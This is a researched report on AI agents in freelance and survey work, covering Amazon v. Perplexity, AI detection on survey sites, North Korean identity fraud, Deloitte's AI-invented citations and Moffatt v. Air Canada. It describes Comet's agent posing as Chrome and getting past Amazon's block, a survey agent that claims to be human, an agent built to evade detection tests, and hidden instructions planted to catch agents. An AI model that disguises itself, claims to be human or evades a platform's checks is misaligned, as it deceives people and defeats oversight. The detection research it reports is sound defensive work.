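Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet. Its optional agent, the Assistant, can log in to a user's Amazon account, look for products and buy them. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter written for Amazon, gives the retailer's account of the dispute. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing orders for its customers through a few Amazon accounts that it managed, and it agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon found Comet's agent working inside customers' own accounts and presenting itself as Google Chrome. Perplexity refused to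 identify the agent, so Amazon blocked it. Amazon says that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

Amazon wanted a simple form of disclosure through the user-agent string, a line of text that browsers send each website to identify the software. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant. Perplexity's problem with disclosure was that any platform able to recognize an agent can also refuse it.

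Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and its California counterpart. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), where a company had used Facebook members' logins with their permission. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Facebook could still revoke the company's access, and that the company's continued use of the site after a cease-and-desist letter was unauthorized access, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains.

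On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to protect one side until the case is decided. Search Engine Journal reported that she treated the user's consent and the platform's authorization as separate requirements, so customers who gave Comet their passwords had met only one. She delayed the order for a week to let Perplexity appeal. The Ninth Circuit then paused it before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

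### The user is the one at the door

On August 4, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction because it decided that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. It did not rule that a user's permission overrides Amazon's refusal.

Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains how this works. Comet runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The Assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's.

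The remaining question was whether Perplexity was using the Assistant to access Amazon's store. The court held that the statute concerns access by a person, that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person", and that the user is the one accessing the store. The California claim failed for the same reason, although that law defines access more broadly.

The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favor. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, so a win for Amazon could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. The court also found weak evidence for the harms Amazon claimed, such as the risk that the Assistant would not choose the best price.

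The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls the ruling legally and technically correct because users operate the tool, a point it had made in its brief supporting Perplexity. The law professor Eric Goldman is less sure that the ruling settles much. In comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, he asks what happens to users if Perplexity isn't liable. He worries about people breaking terms they have never read, but he also asks why the law shouldn't back a website that has clearly refused agents.

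The court kept its decision narrow, saying it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that the result could differ for a more autonomous agent, or one whose developer's servers contact the website directly. A footnote in the opinion also preserves Amazon's power to regulate its users through its terms of service.

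Amazon has since turned to those terms, filing an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If the disputed statement concerns how Comet communicates with Amazon, the accusation could undermine the August ruling, which rests on that point. On September 10, the Ninth Circuit had rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Comet out (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). The case is back in the district court, and the August decision only assessed which side was likely to win.

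Amazon had also begun to block Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, the evening before. It didn't need a court order to do so. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the store from Muse. Constantin adds that Meta declined, and that Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta has said that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Users who sent Muse to Amazon got a pop-up about the terms they had agreed to.

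### How much carries over to freelance accounts

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning applies fairly directly to an operator who runs a browser agent on their own laptop. The operator is the person accessing Upwork or Fiverr, and the agent is a tool. The agent's developer is probably safe from a hacking claim, at least in the western states. The operator is still bound by the platform's terms, and Upwork's ban on bots is the kind of private rule that the footnote does not affect.

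An agent that runs in the cloud is in a different legal position. Many operators would want one that searches for jobs and sends proposals overnight, while their own computer is off. The developer's servers might then log in to the marketplace directly, which Cooley considers riskier than logging in through the user's computer.

If a cloud service keeps sending proposals through hundreds of freelancers' accounts after the marketplace has told it to stop, it looks more like Power Ventures than Comet. Cooley notes that Power Ventures' own systems caused messages to go out directly on Facebook. A shopper's agent mostly deals with a store, while a freelancer's agent writes to other people, who have to spend time reading its messages.

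The operator also has more to lose than a shopper. A shopper shut out of Amazon can buy elsewhere, but a translator who loses her Upwork account loses years of ratings and perhaps most of her income.

*A Man and His Muse AI Agent Sue Meta* (Koebler, 2026) describes how Joe Thomas, who runs a countertop business in South Carolina, lost access to the company's Facebook pages in November 2026. He had given a Muse agent access to the pages, and Meta's moderation system disabled them after flagging a suspected hacker. Meta made both the agent and the moderation system. Thomas got the pages back after a US senator's office stepped in. He is suing Meta for $75,000 and, by the complaint's estimate, lost at least $25,000 of work. The suit may well fail, but the case shows how quickly a platform can cut off a business without proving anything in court.

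Amazon v. Perplexity doesn't deal with deceived clients. A seller receives the same money and ships the same kettle whether Comet or a person places the order. But a client whose translation job is done by an agent may have chosen the seller because of the person in the profile. A ruling that the operator "accessed" the website wouldn't establish that the operator also translated a client's manual.

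## Mechanical Turk, paid surveys and North Korean remote workers: finding out who did the work

Disclosure rules are hard to enforce unless somebody can tell who or what did the work. Survey researchers have measured this problem more carefully than anyone else, because answers from software ruin their data. American employers have also found that some of the remote programmers they hired were North Koreans working under other people's names.

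### A marketplace for human judgment

For 21 years, Amazon Mechanical Turk sold small pieces of human work, such as labeling photographs or answering surveys, often for a few cents each. Its *Participation Agreement* required workers to use their own "human intelligence and independent judgment" and not to let anyone else work through their account. Under the *Acceptable Use Policy*, a worker who used a bot to complete tasks could lose the account and the money in it. Scripts that only helped workers find tasks were generally allowed.

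Upwork's rules are almost the reverse, allowing AI in the work itself but banning most bots that look for jobs. The difference comes from what the client is buying. A translation can be good whoever or whatever wrote it. But Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, point out that an AI agent can answer a survey about shampoo fluently without ever having used any. Such answers are useless to the client.

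Amazon left it to clients to catch bad work. A client with good cause could refuse to pay for a task, but Amazon didn't settle disputes, and payments weren't refundable. If the client made no decision within 30 days, the site approved the work automatically.

By 2023 many workers seemed to be ignoring the ban. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 workers $1 per summary to condense medical abstracts to about 100 words. They had human summaries from an earlier run of the same task, and asked ChatGPT to write 320 more summaries. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to tell the two apart. It was right 99% of the time in their tests.

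The classifier labeled 21 of the 46 new summaries as AI-written at a 50% confidence threshold and 15 at a 98% threshold, which is the source of the often-repeated estimate of 33 to 46%. As a check, Veselovsky and colleagues also recorded the workers' keystrokes. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five as human. But the sample was tiny and chatbots summarize text easily, so the estimate is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

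Amazon closed Mechanical Turk to new customers on July 30, 2026, and told existing users that the change wouldn't affect them. In August it announced that it would close the site to everyone, and it did so on September 30 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026). The announcement gave no reason except that the decision followed "an assessment" (quoted in The Next Web, *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*). AI may have contributed by doing the tasks more cheaply and by making the answers less reliable, but Amazon hasn't said so, and researchers were complaining about the site's data long before ChatGPT.

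### How many survey answers come from AI?

The political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that answers surveys as an invented person with a given age, income and home state. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), he reports that it passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the simple questions researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents. It also consistently claimed to be human when asked.

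Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood's study doesn't show that agents can earn a steady income from surveys. They distinguish a person who gets AI to help with an answer, an agent that completes one survey after a person gives it the link, and an agent that joins a survey site and works there on its own. Westwood tested an agent that completes a survey. An agent working alone would also have to open an account, build a credible history and avoid looking like the site's other fake accounts. One co-author of the reply works for the survey company Prolific, and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply.

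The objection is reasonable for surveys but less reassuring for freelance work. An operator can open the account under their real name, win the job with their real history and then hand the agent the brief. The agent needs only the ability Westwood demonstrated and the skill to do the job.

Several teams have since tried to count AI use on real survey sites, with very different results.

| Study | What it counted | Mechanical Turk | Other sites |
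|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin (data from summer 2025) | Signs of AI help with written answers | 83.7% | 8% on Prolific |
| Prolific-funded study (April 2026) | Text that a human probably didn't write | About 16% | Under 1% across 12 companies |
| Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) | People failing at least one of five AI tests | 41.0% | 6.0% to 19.6% across six sites |

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for any AI help, mainly by recording what people copied and pasted. They also counted anyone who admitted using AI. Someone who wrote an answer and had a chatbot correct the grammar could count. Xu and Malkin found no browser agents, which weren't widely available at the time.

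The Prolific-funded study used the company's own detector, which caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by humans, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). With only 124 human-completed surveys, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 2.4%. Westwood had declined to join the study and notes that outsiders can't test the detector, because Prolific hasn't released it.

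Andrew Gordon, the Prolific researcher who led that study, also had three AI chatbots take the same survey, and they beat humans on nearly every measure of quality. The flagged respondents did much worse, so Gordon thinks most were old-fashioned scripts that fill in forms. Similarly, Xu and Malkin found that only 67.4% of the people they suspected of using AI passed an easy reading question, compared with 90.9% of everyone else, although the chatbots themselves answered it correctly. Perhaps those people used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest at random.

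Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, provide the best evidence because they began by measuring how often real people fail tests meant to detect AI agents. They watched 211 people take the survey in person and had AI agents take it too. Of 12 tests, they kept five that most agents failed and almost all humans passed, though 2.4% of the in-person participants still failed at least one.

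That makes it possible to correct the raw figures. If the five tests catch every agent, and honest people online fail as often as those in the room, the share of agents on Prolific is:

(6.0% − 2.4%) ÷ (100% − 2.4%) ≈ 3.7%

The same calculation gives about 40% for Mechanical Turk. Prolific's figure comes from 12 of 200 people, and Zhang and colleagues couldn't statistically distinguish its failure rate from that of the people in the room. Some of those who failed online may also have been humans who pasted in text or looked things up.

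The tests may also have missed some agents. Experts who didn't know the tests built six agents to avoid detection, and the tests caught them every time. But one expert who knew all the tests built an agent that was never caught. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, versus 8.2 for a human, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody would do this for the money. That argument doesn't protect freelance clients, because an operator paid $400 for a translation could easily afford an extra $6.23.

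### What each kind of check can show

**Text classifiers** estimate how closely a text resembles the output of AI models. Veselovsky and colleagues' classifier worked well because they had many human and AI versions of the same task, whereas the heater company has only one translation of one manual. General-purpose detectors did much worse in 2023, when one of them recognized only six of ten ChatGPT summaries, and Xu and Malkin say such tools are still unreliable. Even a correct result may not answer the client's question, because many careful translators start from a machine draft and a classifier can't show whether anyone then checked the curtain distance against the German text.

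People aren't reliable detectors either. Two raters in Xu and Malkin's study judged which answers looked AI-written, and their judgments conflicted with the copy-and-paste evidence for 17 participants. In 11 of those cases, the raters thought a suspected AI user was human.

**Behavioral signals**, such as typing speed, pasting and switching between windows, come from how someone works rather than what they write. Typing patterns were the best single test in Zhang and colleagues' study, catching every commercial agent that worked alone and flagging none of the people who took part in person. The tests did less well when a person helped the agent. One commercial agent with this help passed all five tests in a third of its runs, though a flaw in the survey's design may have contributed.

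Clients and platforms can also collect these signals only when the work happens on a page they control. Survey respondents work on such a page, but a translator usually works in her own software and uploads a finished file. Upwork can see the upload and perhaps how she typed her messages, but not how she did the translation. Pasting is weak evidence by itself, since 30.7% of the respondents in Xu and Malkin's study copied or pasted at least once.

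**Hidden test questions** are meant to distinguish software from people. A page may contain an instruction that people can't see but an agent reads and follows, or a question that a model can answer and hardly any person can. A client could hide an instruction in a translation job post to find bids that agents wrote and their operators never read. A bid that follows the instruction doesn't show who would do the translation, though. The bidder could be a person who had a chatbot summarize the post, or a blind freelancer whose screen reader read the hidden text aloud.

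Asking workers directly whether AI is doing the work can also help. Three commercial browser agents that Xu and Malkin tried often identified themselves as AI or refused to take surveys meant for humans. The researchers found no signs of AI use among 50 people on Prolific whom they had asked not to use it, compared with four suspected users among 50 who got no such request, though that difference could be chance. In freelance work, a worker's false answer would also help the client in a dispute.

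**Identity documents and live video** can show that a real person with a certain name was present during the check, but not what happens afterwards. Video isn't always proof of presence either. In November 2026, the FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* warned that thieves had used recordings of more than 900 people to impersonate them in fake video meetings. The thieves were stealing cryptocurrency rather than applying for jobs, but a client on a video call could also mistake a recording for a live person.

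**Work logs** record how a deliverable was made, through saved drafts, a file's edit history or screenshots taken during paid hours. They are the most useful evidence for the heater manual, because a draft with tracked corrections suggests that somebody compared the two languages. The client still can't tell from a log who was at the keyboard, and software can produce edits as well as text. Constant screenshots also expose a freelancer's private messages and other clients' files, which is hard to justify for a $400 job. The client may learn more from a ten-minute call in which the translator explains a few difficult choices.

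### False alarms and lost accounts

A detector with low error rates can still wrongly flag many people if most sellers are human. Suppose a freelance site has 10,000 sellers and 5% of them are undisclosed agents. A detector that catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 2% of the humans would flag 475 agents and 190 humans. These numbers are invented, though the 2% is close to the rate Zhang and colleagues measured.

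Agents flagged: 500 × 0.95 = 475

Humans flagged: 9,500 × 0.02 = 190

Innocent share of those flagged: 190 ÷ (475 + 190) ≈ 29%

If the site suspends everyone the detector flags, 190 of the 665 suspended sellers are innocent. That share depends heavily on how common undisclosed agents are. If they make up 1% of sellers, about 68% of those flagged are innocent, but at 40%, roughly the estimate for Mechanical Turk, about 3% are. No freelance site has published a reliable figure for its own sellers, so nobody can say which case is closest to Upwork or Fiverr.

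Repeated checks make the problem worse. If the site checks every job and the errors are independent, a human translator who does 50 jobs a year has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.98^50). The errors probably aren't independent, though, because someone who always writes in a separate program and pastes the result may set off the same detector every time. A platform could then mistake her fifth flag for strong confirmation of the first four.

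False alarms mostly hurt the seller. Computer Weekly spoke to Mechanical Turk workers whose accounts Amazon had suspended. They could no longer work or receive payments, though they could still shop on Amazon. Support staff passed them between departments or told them to open a new account. One worker pointed out that opening a second account broke Amazon's rules and had led to other suspensions. Anyone who did open one lost the qualifications they had earned.

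A platform could avoid much of this by treating a flag as a reason to look more closely. Reviewing all 665 flagged sellers for 20 minutes each would take about 220 hours, which is manageable for a large marketplace. The reviewer could ask for drafts or a short call, and the site could let the seller finish current jobs during the review. Upwork's penalties for bots already range from a warning to a permanent block, so it could save the block for cases with better evidence than a score. A seller can't contest a score on appeal without knowing what behavior produced it, but a full explanation would also help dishonest operators. The platform could instead show the evidence to an independent reviewer.

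The reviewer would also need to know which rule the seller may have broken. Upwork generally allows AI in the work, so a detector can correctly identify AI use in a translation that breaks no rule.

### North Korean workers under American names

Some accounts that look like bots belong to people using someone else's identity. The researcher Leib Litman found Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk worker IDs for sale, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Many of the supposed bots he studied were people abroad who spoke little English and wanted to earn money from surveys.

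North Korea does this on a much larger scale. It sends out thousands of IT workers who get remote jobs at Western companies under false or borrowed names and pass most of their pay to the government, which is under international sanctions. CBS News reported that US officials estimate the scheme earned nearly $800 million in 2024. AI makes the deception easier. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used its model Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and do the work once they were hired. An employer in such a case could be wrong about both who the worker was and how much of the work that person did.

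The scheme extended to freelance sites. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, ran a website called Upworksell.com where overseas IT workers could buy or rent stolen identities. According to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*, the workers used the identities to get hired through freelance platforms based in California and Pennsylvania. Didenko managed as many as 871 identities. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 60 months in prison, and he agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million.

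An overseas worker also needs to appear to be in the United States. The employer typically sends a laptop to an American address, where a paid helper plugs it in and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad. A home with several such machines is called a laptop farm. In September 2026, federal agents raided more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*). Prosecutors also charged two Americans with helping a group of North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies. They charged 14 people in all (Otto, 2026, *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*).

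The scheme has moved beyond programming. *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes workers using the same false identities and laptop farms in those fields.

### What happened to the people who lent their names

Three American men let overseas workers apply for jobs in their names. The Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* says the applications passed employers' checks, including video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting. The men cooperated and their identities were real, so better document checks wouldn't have found a forgery.

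The table compares those three with two men who hosted laptops, whose cases appear in the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*. All five were sentenced in 2026.

| Person | What he provided | What he earned | Prison | What he had to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Travis | His identity and a place for the laptop | At least $51,397 | 12 months | $193,265 |
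| Jason Salazar | The same | At least $4,500 | None announced | $409,876 |
| Audricus Phagnasay | The same | At least $3,450 | None announced | $681,926 |
| Matthew Knoot | A place for laptops | $15,100 | 18 months | $30,200 |
| Erick Prince | A place for laptops, and workers supplied through his company | $89,000 | 18 months | $89,000 |

Phagnasay had to forfeit almost 200 times what he is known to have earned. The three identity lenders' forfeitures add up to about $1.285 million, close to the $1.28 million that employers paid in salaries. The court seems to have made the lenders forfeit all the pay issued in their names, rather than just their own small share of it. Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, organizers of a larger operation that used more than 80 stolen identities, received longer prison sentences of 108 and 92 months, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ's Big Win in North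 Korean IT Worker Fraud Scheme* (2026).

The employers recovered little from the helpers. In Knoot's case, companies paid more than $250,000 in wages and then spent over $500,000 inspecting and repairing their systems. The court ordered him to pay them $15,100, about 3% of the cleanup cost. The people whose identities were stolen were also harmed, because employers reported the workers' income to the tax authorities under the victims' names.

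These were crimes of fraud and sanctions evasion, and an American who lets an AI agent translate a manual through his own account isn't doing anything comparable. But the cases show the risk of renting an account to a stranger who says they only need it to run an agent. The account holder can't easily check who the stranger is or what work they will do, and investigators will find the account holder first.

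### An identity check and the work that follows

The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) reports that the workers increasingly pay Americans to appear on camera, attend interviews and verify identities for them. It advises companies that no single sign is reliable and recommends "identity in depth", with several checks throughout employment.

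What freelance platforms have changed is less clear. The Justice Department didn't name the two platforms or describe any new safeguards when it announced Didenko's sentence. The FBI seized Upworksell.com in 2024, which closed one source of rented accounts but didn't change how the platforms check sellers.

Continuing checks are better documented at survey companies. Rothschild and colleagues say that Prolific and CloudResearch keep a lasting identity for each participant, compare behavior across surveys and look for devices or accounts that seem connected. This makes it hard for one person to run hundreds of fake respondents. Xu and Malkin found that 40.8% of their Mechanical Turk participants used closely related internet addresses, while none of their Prolific participants did. A freelance site could use similar methods to detect that 30 translators supposedly in different cities all work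 from the same computer.

Those methods wouldn't catch a translator who has one account, uses her own name and computer, and gives every job to an agent. Her passport is genuine, and she can appear on video whenever the platform asks. An identity check shows who opened the account and may show whom the heater company can ask for a refund. The company would have to ask her about the translation to find out whether she read the German manual.

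## Defective work: Deloitte's refunded report and Air Canada's chatbot

Two well-documented cases from outside the freelance platforms show how claims over defective work have been resolved when AI made the mistake. The consulting firm Deloitte repaid part of its fee for an error-filled government report, and Air Canada had to compensate a passenger who had relied on its chatbot. Neither case involved an agent that took on a job, since Deloitte's staff used AI as a tool and the chatbot only answered customers' questions.

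### Books that nobody had written

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that penalizes people on unemployment benefits who miss appointments or don't meet other requirements. Deloitte had to compare the system's computer code with the law and official policy. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

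Deloitte delivered its final report on July 4, 2025. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, was the first to point out its errors, according to Graphic Online's *Deloitte to pay money back after using AI to write $440,000 report*. On August 22 a journalist sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of suspicious references. The list appears in the department's *Documents released under FOI*, a set of letters and emails disclosed under Australia's freedom of information law.

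Two of the references in Deloitte's report were to books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. Deloitte cited one of them on five pages. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams also appeared to be invented. Deloitte gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney and used it to support a point about modular software design, although the article criticizes excessive conditions on benefits. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*).

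In a letter to the Department of Finance on September 2, Deloitte (2025) said that just before delivery its staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format" the citations. For the citations, they gave the AI the source list, the draft citations and a style guide. A model that has to complete a citation may invent a plausible title or page number to fill a gap. Deloitte wrote that its staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, in an apology to the employment department, Deloitte (2025) conceded that its staff had not followed the appropriate review and oversight processes.

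### What the department had agreed to

The department had approved some use of AI, but not for the citations. Deloitte had proposed analyzing the system's code with a tool based on ChatGPT, and the department agreed after assessing the plan, on condition that the tool ran in the department's own cloud account.

Deloitte and the employment department disagree about when the department learned of the second use. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed its client of the "nature and cause" of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, replied in a letter on September 8 that Deloitte had apologized for badly transcribed references but had never blamed AI for them. She also wrote that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI.

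A client can make the same mistake on a small job. If the heater company lets its translator use AI to look up technical terms, it may assume she does the rest herself. The company would be safer if it listed the tasks AI may do and required her to ask before using it for anything else.

Deloitte sent a corrected report on September 26, and the department published it a week later, just before a long weekend. In the new version, Deloitte disclosed the approved code-analysis tool, but its list of changes omitted the tools that had produced the bad citations.

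Rudge noticed that some invented references now had five or more real ones in their place. He told reporters that this suggested the original claim "wasn't based on any one particular evidentiary source". If he is right, someone made the claim before finding support for it, which is worse than a formatting error. Deloitte maintained that none of its findings or recommendations had changed. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the report again on February 3, 2026, to make further corrections, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page.

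### The last instalment

Rishniw asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. She argued that this payment depended on a final report that met professional quality standards, and that Deloitte hadn't delivered one. Deloitte refunded the instalment, which was about 22% of the contract price.

In *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, the Australian Greens object that governments hire contractors for expertise and should at least be able to expect them to check their work. A full refund would have been hard to justify, though, because the department kept the code analysis and still relied on the recommendations. There is no sign that anyone compensated the department for the weeks its staff spent on the problem.

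No court ruled on the Deloitte report, so the refund doesn't show what the department could have won in a lawsuit. Deloitte also had reasons to pay that had nothing to do with the contract. By December 2025 the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved government suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). Few clients on a freelance site have that much influence over a seller.

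### More reports and a suspension

A Deloitte report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador on the shortage of nurses and doctors cited several fake studies under real researchers' names, according to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025). The report cost C$1.6 million. Internal emails show that Deloitte helped write the government's response to the press, according to *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026).

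In a third case, Deloitte was asked for a refund even though it had disclosed its AI use in advance. Western Australia paid A$166,000 for a study of merging three universities, in which Deloitte acknowledged using AI to gather research, summarize and proofread. In October 2026, a Reddit post pointed out invented references. Deloitte called them minor, and the government told it to fix and reissue the study. The Guardian then found wrong sums in the appendix, including a total of A$399 million for two costs that add up to A$659 million, according to Stanciuc's *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (2026). The government asked Deloitte to speed up its refund and suspended the firm from state work in November, according to Cedar News' *Debacle Reported by Deloitte suspended by WA government after AI* (2026). The disclosure had warned the client to look for mistakes, but Deloitte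 was still responsible for delivering correct figures.

In August 2026 an American appeals board found that a contractor may have used AI to falsify financial documents in a payment dispute, according to *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* (Robles, 2026). Either side could try the same thing in a dispute on a freelance site, where the reviewer may see only screenshots and uploaded files.

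No published ruling from 2026 seems to address a freelancer whose agent delivered bad work. Most such disputes probably end in a platform's private process or with the client giving up, and neither produces a public judgment.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, discounts for people traveling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already traveled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow applications after the trip.

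Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the discount within a week. Air Canada refused it, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, mostly online and without lawyers.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The best-known version of the argument, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, is the tribunal's paraphrase. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called that "a remarkable submission" and answered that the airline was responsible for what the chatbot told customers because the chatbot was just a part of its website.

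Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, a claim in tort rather than contract. It requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, a failure to take reasonable care, reasonable reliance on the statement, and a resulting loss, and Rivers found all five. He saw no reason why a passenger should have to check one part of an airline's website against another.

Air Canada also pointed to its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so that defense failed. A company that produced a clear exclusion clause might have done better.

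Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, for a total of C$812.02. On his own figures, the damages should have been C$670.88, because his total for the two tickets was C$10 too low and his total for one of the discounted fares was C$10 too high.

The decision bound Air Canada, but no court has to follow it. Business Law Today cautions that it is "not a court decision". Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email to other law academics, calls it a "low-level decision" that analyzes the problem superficially. In assessing damages, for example, Rivers set out to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false statement, and he accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at full price. But he awarded the missing discount, which is closer to enforcing the chatbot's promise.

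The central point of the Air Canada ruling was never very controversial. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier cases that held people liable for their pre-programmed automated tools. A court could reach the same result without citing Moffatt.

The ruling is most useful to a freelance client when an agent makes a false statement before the contract begins. Suppose the operator's agent assures the heater company that an engineer will check every safety distance, but there is no engineer. The company relied on that statement when it chose the seller, and the operator can hardly defend itself by blaming the software.

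### What the seller promised

By default, contract law holds whoever promised the work responsible for it, whatever tool they used. A translator who gives the heater company's manual to an AI agent still owes the company a translation, just as a builder who hires a bad plumber still owes the customer a working bathroom. In its letters, Deloitte traced the false citations to AI tools but never suggested that this excused it from correcting them.

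The seller isn't responsible for every error. If the German original gives the wrong curtain distance, an accurate translation will repeat it. A client who agrees to accept unchecked AI output at a lower price also has little basis for complaint when it contains the usual mistakes.

How much the client has to prove depends on the contract's wording. A seller who promises "an accurate translation, ready to print" has promised a result, so a wrong number is a breach even if she was careful. If the contract doesn't set a standard, the law in many countries adds one as an implied term, which is an unwritten promise that forms part of the contract. In Britain, the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982 requires businesses to provide services with reasonable care and skill, and American courts often require workmanlike performance.

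Courts measure reasonable care against a competent person in the same trade. If an operator's agent gets a safety distance wrong in a translated manual, she can't defend herself by showing that it makes fewer mistakes than other agents, or even than most translators. A careful translator checks the numbers in a safety manual against the original, and she didn't. Deloitte would have found it hard to argue that checking was unnecessary, because it had trained its staff to review all AI output against the sources.

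But an operator who checked every line and missed one ambiguous sentence may have taken reasonable care. If she promised only reasonable care, the heater company could lose even though the manual is wrong.

### Redo, refund or damages

The cheapest remedy is usually to have the seller fix the work. This suits a translation with one wrong number, if the client still trusts the seller to find any others. An agent can redo a job in minutes, but it may introduce new errors, so the client has to check the whole file again.

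A client can also get a refund. Useless work may justify a full refund, and partly usable work justifies a partial one, as in Deloitte's case.

Damages are supposed to put the client where it would have been if the seller had kept the promise. Suppose the heater company has paid $400 for the translation and $6,000 to print 5,000 manuals when it notices the mistake. A new translator charges $500, and the company has to print everything again:

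$500 + $6,000 = $6,500

That is more than 16 times the fee, and several rules can reduce that amount. The first comes from the English case *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854). A carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft to engineers who needed it as the pattern for a new one, and the mill stood idle. The carrier didn't have to pay for the mill's lost profits because it had no reason to know that the mill had no spare. The heater company should therefore state in the brief that it will print 5,000 copies. It also can't recover the cost of copies it printed after noticing the mistake, because clients are expected to limit their losses.

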